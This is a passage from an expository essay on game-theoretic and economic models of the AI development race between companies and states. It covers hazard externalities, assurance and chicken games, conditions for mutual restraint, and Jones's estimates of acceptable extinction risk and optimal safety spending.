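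Gan assumed the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, setting it at the level that makes racing developers spend half their compute on capability research. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25 per cent hurdle, and the remaining 7.5 points, or 91 per cent, are attributed to the contest. If developers also hurry because they are overconfident about their own models, or because investors want revenue sooner, the contest's share would include those effects too. The 91 per cent is therefore weak evidence about why actual companies race.

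People who think the danger is small can explain the race without a contest. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers past the 50 per cent share, so Gan can't fit the model. He cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but those surveys don't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

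The fit also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is packed into less time, so each month with a dangerous model in use is riskier and hurrying avoids more danger. In a 9-month takeoff, the danger from extra exposure is 6.4 per cent a month instead of 2.6, while the benefit of extra knowledge barely changes. This is a serious gap because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the length of the takeoff run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff still race, but not at the speed he assumed, and they put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows.

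The fit also fails in two other cases, both of which make delay less useful. In one, a 12-month pause leaves the risk above about 49 per cent instead of cutting it to 40 per cent. In the other, more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from models in use rather than from training stronger ones.

The assumption that time makes AI safer matters more than any of these limits. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even the common rule would not slow development. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because the final system is under control and helps make its successors safe. Someone who doubts either assumption has little reason to accept the 6 per cent figure, even if they agree that competition makes companies hurry.

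Developers also go faster when safety methods improve, as in the earlier example of two countries that share research. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept to the same speed. But they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Requiring every developer to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety has a similar effect. Racing developers move compute from customers to capability research, which rises to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe is 53.6 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it is 4.1 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it asks for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

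### More developers, shared research and lone restraint

Each additional developer strengthens the others' incentive to race, because each of them takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. In Gan's scenario, developers devote 11 per cent of their compute to capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 per cent when there are four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two developers to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

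These figures assume that the number of developers doesn't change the total hazard at a given speed, so four developers are more dangerous than two only if they go faster. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, extra rivals may make each one slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one developer to five.

In Gan's analysis, an ideal form of open source would slow the industry to the pace of the common rule. Every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which removes the contest. Each developer's research is now a third of the common effort, so it brings that developer's own success forward by only a third as much as before. The developer still counts only a third of the hazard, but because the benefit of speed has shrunk by the same proportion, it weighs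 hazard against time exactly as the common rule does.

Real publication would fall well short of this. A developer could still get ahead by publishing late or keeping part of its research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. The catastrophe he models is a loss of control over AI, so he doesn't count the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with published methods. The result shows what removes the incentive to race, but it is a poor argument for releasing today's models.

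One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. Suppose one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the 0.06 per cent share and stays there. Its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, because each now has an even chance of the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the developer cuts only to 10 per cent, its rivals cut only to 46 and the probability is 68 per cent, compared with 52 if all three had cut to 10.

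If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals may not even slow down in response. When all *N* developers start at about the same speed, the rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business each developer keeps anyway. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. With three developers, the threshold is three times that business, which is the value Gan chose, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals in his scenario. With four developers, the threshold is eight times.

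In Gan's model, each developer keeps the share it picked at the start, so it can't adjust to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this restriction. In its model, a company may stop because it expects its rival to see it stop and do the same.

### When a new company takes resources from safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers who, unlike Gan's, can cut their safety work to go faster. Companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Speed improves a company's chance of being first, while safety work lowers the chance that AGI destroys everyone but delays its arrival. When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more companies,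 they put more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

They also find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a company suffers in a catastrophe whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

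Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, every company loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 per cent. A company on its own would expect 60 − 80 = −20 from building AGI, so it would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the company expects −80 from staying out and 30 − 80 = −50 from joining the race with an even chance of winning, if its entry doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. Both therefore race, although each would get 0 if neither did. This can't happen in Gan's model, because a catastrophe leaves a developer with nothing and finishing is always worth something.

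Competition between developers could explain why executives warn about AI and call for regulation while spending billions on building it. But a company that wanted rules to hold back its rivals would say the same things, so the executives may not be sincere.

In both models, more competitors make the race more dangerous, but for different reasons. In Gan's model, a new company brings its own compute, and every company takes resources away from customers. In the other model, the new company gets part of an existing pool, and every company takes resources away from safety. The conclusion therefore depends less on any one assumption, although both papers assume a large reward for being first and a catastrophe that harms everyone. Armstrong and colleagues found the same, except that extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than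 cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The models differ on how rivals respond to one cautious company. According to UChicago News, if a company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, speed up or do nothing, depending on the prize. But in both models, a promise the company could quietly break would not be enough.

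Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues warn that limiting compute could make AGI more dangerous when only a few companies are racing, because those companies can put extra resources into safety as well as speed. They find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer below the critical number of companies and more dangerous above it. They also find that merging companies, or adding a cautious public project, can sometimes help. Any agreement among competitors to slow down would also have to satisfy competition law.

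### From companies to states

Governments face the hazard externality too, but probably to a lesser degree than companies do. A company in Gan's model counts only its own losses, whereas a government also counts the lives of its citizens. The larger the country, the larger the share of the total loss its government counts.

Competition may be stronger between states than between companies. A company that comes second can often keep its customers and catch up later, whereas a government may fear that coming second in AI would leave it permanently vulnerable to a rival. In Gan's model of companies, doubling the effect of a head start on the odds of winning raises the probability of catastrophe to 81 per cent, and halving it lowers the probability to 49 per cent. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing over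 a dangerous military technology and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large chance of victory. An agreement could therefore reduce the danger partly by making defeat less harmful, for instance by credibly promising to share the benefits of advanced AI. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this conclusion, since lower enmity always makes the race safer in that model.

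Each side may also believe that it would handle the technology more safely than its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes actors who justify going faster this way. The developers in Gan's model are all equally careful and agree on the danger, so his common rule suits them equally. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a limit if each thought the other was the dangerous one.

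Some of the remedies for companies don't work between states. A government can impose a common rule on the companies in its territory, but not on another country. Countries can't merge as companies can, although they could run a joint project. Open source works in Gan's model because every competitor shares one frontier, but a government that published its country's research without getting the same in return would help a rival catch up.

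Countries also differ from Gan's three symmetric developers because one country is usually ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. In his scenario, the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for longer than six months without losing its lead, but not indefinitely.

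A rule that makes one country safer can make the world less safe. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk and a required lag for the models used in research. The lag appears similar to the waiting period Amodei proposed. Both rules lower the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe. But if the follower keeps racing, they raise the chance that one of the two does, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

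## When rivals restrain themselves without a treaty

If the leader slows down, the follower's decision to keep racing depends on what it expects to gain and lose. In the earlier table of two countries, each did better by racing whatever the other did, so only a penalty could stop them. Other researchers think that governments face different payoffs. A country that would suffer badly from its own accident may want to hold back as long as its rival does too. An agreement would then mainly have to convince each side that the other intends to hold back.

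### Three games that differ by one number

Suppose a country racing alone in that prisoner's dilemma does itself more damage, so that it gets −5 instead of 5, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −25, B: −5 |
| **A races** | A: −5, B: −25 | A: −20, B: −20 |

A now does best by copying B, and B by copying A, so there are two Nash equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Both countries like pacing together best, so neither would break a promise that it expected the other to keep. But either may still race if it doubts that the other will pace. With these payoffs, A should pace only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pace. If racing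 alone gave a country −15, a one in four chance that B paces would be enough.

Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two countries racing at once are far more dangerous than one, so each gets −40 instead of −20.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −25, B: 5 |
| **A races** | A: 5, B: −25 | A: −40, B: −40 |

This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each country wants to race if the other paces and to pace if the other races. In both stable outcomes, one country races and the other paces, and each prefers to be the one racing. A government might therefore try to appear unable to stop, for example by spending heavily on data centres or publicly ruling out a pause. If both governments do this, both countries race, which is the worst outcome for each.

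An agreement must do something different in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it must penalise racing. In the assurance game, it must reassure each side that the other will pace. In chicken, it must settle who gives way, perhaps by having the sides take turns or by paying the one that yields. If both sides are to pace in chicken, it must also take away the 5 that a lone racer gains. Suppose an inspector proves that B has stopped. A then has a reason to stop as well in the assurance game and a reason to race in chicken, while in the prisoner's dilemma A's incentive to race is unchanged.

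*A Theory of International AI Coordination* argues that the payoffs determine which game two AI rivals are in, and so how likely they are to cooperate. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes an assurance problem, in which restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to give each side that confidence without requiring trust.

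In models published by the think tank RAND, fear of catastrophe can give rivals a reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, as summarised in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

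### How much fear it takes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) calculates how large that cost has to be. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work).

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its system is safe if it wins, but it moves more slowly. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they chose after reviewing surveys of experts. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. In a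 catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can be larger than 1. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and *σ*, the uncertainty about the technology. When *σ* is small, a slight lead or a slight cut in safety precautions nearly decides the race.

Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and *s* the chance that a racing state's system is safe, here 0.85. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. With *σ* at 0.1, this turns even odds into about 4.5 to 1. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

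*C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1

and it prefers to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ *s* × *W* × *q* × (*e*^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1

The table shows the results of these formulas in five cases. Where the states are unequal, the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* is at least | Pauses even if the rival races, when *C* is at least |
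|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues call this region "Preemption", and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, which they call "Trust". Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"), so a treaty is unnecessary. A smaller prize for winning lowers both thresholds. More uncertainty also lowers them, because cutting corners then improves the odds by less.

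Unequal states can also end up in "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the follower races. For the pair in the last two rows, this happens when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader would probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks, while the follower sees the leader's pause as its only chance to win. Above 3.6, the follower pauses too, because it knows the leader will.

These figures help with a disagreement about close races. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, while Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to sprint is strongest when the states are evenly matched. A truce between equals can hold once *C* reaches 1.6, but until *C* reaches 8.9 they can also get stuck in a race that neither wants. The unequal pair can't hold a truce until *C* reaches 3.6, but from then on it is sure to pause. Equal states therefore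 have more use for an agreement.

Aditya Sinha, a policy commentator writing in The New Indian Express, applies the four regions to Amodei's September essay and calls it "a Subversion document". He argues that Amodei assumes China will not stop and relies on export controls to keep it behind, although Subversion ends only when the follower becomes more afraid. The model's formulas support him on that last point. If export controls doubled the leader's lead, the follower would need a *C* of 4.1 instead of 3.6 before it would pause. But the race would be less dangerous while it continued, because the follower's chance of overtaking a leader that pauses would fall from 38 to 8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from 5.7 to 1.1 per cent.

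In Roussel and colleagues' model, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. Although they call this pause a moratorium, it is milder than a real ban, which would take the prize away from both states. A state confident of winning would need a larger *C* to accept such a ban.

They also argue that governments' fear is growing, and cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. This evidence only weakly supports the claim that a moratorium is getting closer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and little of the evidence concerns what Chinese leaders believe. In the model, *C* is also relative to the value of winning, so if governments' fear of AI and their desire for it have grown at the same rate,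 *C* has not changed.

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and China, the countries that matter most. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Their case fits the assurance game better than Safe Harmony, since two states that would each hold back whatever the other did would have little use for audits. If the payoffs are instead those of a prisoner's dilemma, audits have to come with penalties.

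Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the power that AI could give a state, which they say is why the United States and China invest so much in AI. In the model, that puts *W* close to 1. A reader who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe can accept all the mathematics and still side with them.

### Racing at an expected loss

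In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter rivals at all. In his model, a state can deploy AGI now or let its rival deploy first. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both states suffer damage *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the prize if the system is safe. The payoffs are

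leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A state would rather lead than follow when the first line exceeds the second. The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both and cancels, which leaves

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

Leading is worth more than nothing only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*]

In an example where leading costs 1, a catastrophe does 20 in damage to each state, the probability of safety is 0.8 and the follower receives 0.2 of the prize, a state prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds about 2.1. It expects to gain from leading only if the prize exceeds about 7.8. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 5, the leader expects 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 and the follower expects 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, so each state races to lead because following would be worse. Doubling the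 damage to 40 leaves the lower threshold at 2.1 but raises the upper one to about 14.1, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states race at an expected loss.

The argument compares leading with following and leaves out the case where neither state deploys and both get 0. Tan acknowledges this, saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will accelerate. If a state can instead expect its rival to wait, the damage no longer cancels out of the comparison, because the state can avoid it by waiting too.

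Suppose that both states choose at the same time, and that if both deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With a prize of 5, each state does better by making the same choice it expects its rival to make. If the rival waits, waiting yields 0 and deploying yields −1.8. If the rival deploys, deploying yields −2.5 on average and waiting yields −3.2. This is an assurance game, but the same payoff structure produces other games when the prize is larger or smaller.

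| Value of the prize | What the two states face |
|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | Neither wants to deploy |
| 2.1 to 7.8 (suicide region) | Assurance game |
| 7.8 to 11.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 11.25 | Deploying is worth it for the two together |

The leader's and follower's payoffs add up to zero at the 11.25 boundary. Tan uses this boundary as the point from which a planner who cared about both states would deploy.

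Reassurance could therefore persuade states in the suicide region to wait, but this gets harder as the prize grows. With a prize of 5, a state should wait if it sees at least a 28 per cent chance that its rival will wait too. With a prize of 7, that chance must be at least about 69 per cent. Above 7.8, reassurance fails because a state would deploy even if it were certain that its rival would wait.

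During the Cold War, a superpower that did not launch a nuclear first strike could expect the peace to continue, so its payoff from waiting was about 0, and the prospect of a more destructive war made striking first less attractive. Tan argues that a state which waits on AGI has no such protection, because an accident with its rival's AGI would affect it anyway. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that the US and Chinese governments both know the technology is unsafe, but each fears even more that the other will get it first.

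Restraint is less likely when each state distrusts its rival's engineers. Suppose an accident would do damage of 20, and each state puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70. Each then expects damage of 6 if it follows and 4 if it leads, so it would rather lead however small the prize. The more damage such a state expects from an accident, the stronger its reason to lead.

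### Pacing at the speed of safety research

States and companies can usually watch each other and change course, but models in which each side chooses only once leave this out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking companies that can adjust their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Unlike in their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a company that has stopped can start again. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

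The danger depends on a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle at a given time. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. A catastrophe that would end both companies' profits can happen at any time while the more capable company is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

A company's profit grows at the rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrinks at the rate *β* when its rival does, with *α* larger than *β*. If both race, each company's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, it grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*). Pacing therefore costs each of them (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in growth and spares them the hazard. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

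hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The hazard may rise as the companies get further ahead of safety. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

One of their examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. If one unit of time is ten years, a company racing at full speed adds 20 percentage points to its own annual profit growth and takes 10 off its rival's, and both discount the future at 30 per cent a year. Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and 5 per cent if both pace, so pacing together is better when the hazard exceeds 5 per cent a year, and the effective hazard in the example is 9 per cent. Pacing forever is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 years of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.4 years.

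When the hazard is below 5 per cent, companies can't sustain a promise to pace forever. A company that races sets the frontier itself, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same hazard as if both raced and earns at least as much. It can therefore always secure the payoff from both racing, which at such a low hazard is higher than the payoff from both pacing.

A second cutoff for the hazard, (1 − *g*)*α* or 10 per cent a year, applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader keeps to the threshold for a short time, it avoids the danger, because it is the one at the frontier, but gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of its own profit growth. When the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader slows down even though its rival won't, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

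| Effective hazard | In general | In the example, per year | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | below 5% | Racing |
| Intermediate | between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| High | above (1 − *g*)*α* | above 10% | Pacing |

The intermediate range is another assurance problem. Suppose one company is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold, and considers staying there until its rival catches up. Waiting is worth about 3.7 years of current profit if the rival then paces too, but 3.40 if the rival keeps racing, which is slightly less than the 3.45 from racing at once. The leader makes the same sacrifice in both cases, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what it expects its rival to do afterwards.

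A threat can create that expectation. Each company paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never rises above the second cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is better than racing for both companies. It requires no court or treaty, but each company has to see what the other is building, which is harder when the companies keep their most capable models hidden in-house.

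The companies also have to reach an understanding early enough. If they are already above the threshold, pausing means losing growth while dangerous models stay in use. With a constant hazard of 9 per cent a year and the other numbers as before, two evenly matched companies will wait for safety research only if it can catch up within about 15 months. If it needs longer, both keep racing, although they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

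Faster safety research makes restraint possible in more cases here. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4, because companies give up less growth by keeping pace with safety research. In Gan's model, more productive safety research led racing developers to speed up, which offset part of its benefit. The two results are compatible because better research can make racing safer for developers who would race anyway while also reducing the growth lost by waiting for those who would hold back if their rivals did.

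The percentages depend on how fast profits grow. If one unit of time is a year instead of ten, the cutoffs become hazards of 0.5 and 1 a year, or a 39 and a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year. Companies in a business growing that quickly would race and accept a one in three chance of disaster each year rather than give up growth. The condition describes only when restraint suits the companies. Because they count only their own profits, the public would want restraint much sooner.

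### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint lowers the risk and whether the other side can respond to it.

| Model | Does the risk fall if one side holds back? | Can the other side respond? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption* | No, because the rival deploys instead | No | Both race, even at a loss |
| Gan | Partly, by that developer's share | No | All race, somewhat slower when the danger is greater |
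| Roussel and colleagues | Only if the cautious side still wins | No | Depends on the cost of catastrophe |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, if the leader holds back | Yes | Racing, pacing or either, depending on the hazard |

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states with *σ* at 0.1 face a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if both race. If one pauses, the chance falls only to 12.3 per cent, because the pausing state wins just 18 per cent of the time. When the 88 per cent leader pauses alone, the chance falls to 5.7 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that holds back removes the danger until its rival catches up, while a follower that holds back removes none of it. One country's restraint therefore reduces the danger most when the country is well ahead and can act for all its companies. A country with several rivals close behind can do little alone, and is closer to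 the situation Tan describes.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals can have reason to hold back if each can respond to the other's racing. Suppose that countries A and B play the original game repeatedly and that each will race forever once the other has raced. A country that races first gains 5 in that round and loses 20 in every later one. If there is always at least a 20 per cent chance of another round, the expected later loss is at least 5, so racing brings no net gain.

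RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models states that meet repeatedly until AGI arrives and can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that would share in the catastrophe it risks has some reason of its own not to cheat. But when cheating is a way to reach AGI first, only the threat of being caught and punished deters it, and that threat weakens as AGI seems closer. In one example, cheating becomes the better choice once each round has more than an 80 per cent chance of being the last. RAND suggests that states agree in advance to tie what each gets after AGI to how it behaved before, because that threat would still work even in the last round.

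Repeated contact doesn't always encourage restraint. In Root's model, it worsens the rivalry between the United States and China, as do the prospect of decisive new weapons and the option of striking first. Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from the goal, but to set off a sprint when one learns that the other is about to reach it.

Governments have so far acted as if they were in more than one of these games. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes the US-China summit in September, where Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was and Xi Jinping stressed a shared duty to keep AI under human control. The article predicts cooperation on incident reporting and common tests before any limit on capabilities. In those areas, each side gains by taking part if the other does.

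TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Each has its own reasons to keep command of its forces, so the understanding may survive without inspections. It is weak evidence of whether either government would slow down its AI companies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the competition for technological advantage would continue.

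## What an agreement is worth and what it costs

The games so far used invented payoffs. A government considering a real agreement would have to estimate how much its people would give up for a lower chance of catastrophe, and how much they would lose if the benefits of AI came later. The members have a gain to divide only if their total for the first amount is larger than their total for the second. Otherwise they have nothing to bargain over, however well they could enforce the agreement.

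### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, works through this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction for each year of use. He asks how many years society should use it.

In his model, a person's wellbeing in a year depends on consumption *c*:

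*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

Death counts as 0, and the constant *ū* makes life worth more than that. Risk aversion, *γ*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, the last term becomes log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can never rise above *ū*.

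Society should use the AI until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* years of consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, society should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on *γ*. When *γ* is 1, life gains value so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, a 57 per cent rise in consumption is enough, which takes 4.5 years at a total risk of 4 per cent. When *γ* is 3, society should stop using the AI after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all for any of these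 values of *γ*. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

He also considers a single gamble. Society can decline the AI and keep growing at 2 per cent a year, or accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for much faster growth. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Unlimited consumption at once |
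|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk once *γ* reaches 2. At that value, with today's American consumption set to 1, wellbeing is now 6 and can never exceed 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, people should accept a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14 per cent, to go from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually bring them most of the way anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

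Longer lives can justify more risk than higher incomes because they don't lose value in this way. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the model, it also lowers the rate at which people discount the future from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. That increase alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of losing the future. A government that expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease could therefore reasonably accept a risk that it would refuse for higher incomes.

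These thresholds show how an agreement could create value. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. A society with a *γ* of 2 that expected death rates to halve would accept the 6 per cent risk but not the 75 per cent one. If it expected only faster growth, it would reject both and want a ban or an even slower pace.

Jones asks whether to take the gamble, whereas an agreement on pace mostly affects when. He notes that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. In a forum post on Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden adds an option to pause and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower thresholds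 for acceptable risk.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this reasoning to estimate how much of its income the United States should spend on making AI safer. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

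If *s* is the share of income to spend, his condition is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a 1 per cent risk, and remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the product of the three is 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8 per cent of income.

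Jones's main case assumes that spending reduces risk more effectively. The risk of extinction over the next ten years is again 1 per cent, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If Americans also valued one future generation as large as the present population, the best level of spending would be 29.5 per cent of output a year.

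Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The average depends heavily on the ranges he chose, especially for how well spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The result is still useful because it doesn't depend on valuing future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes.

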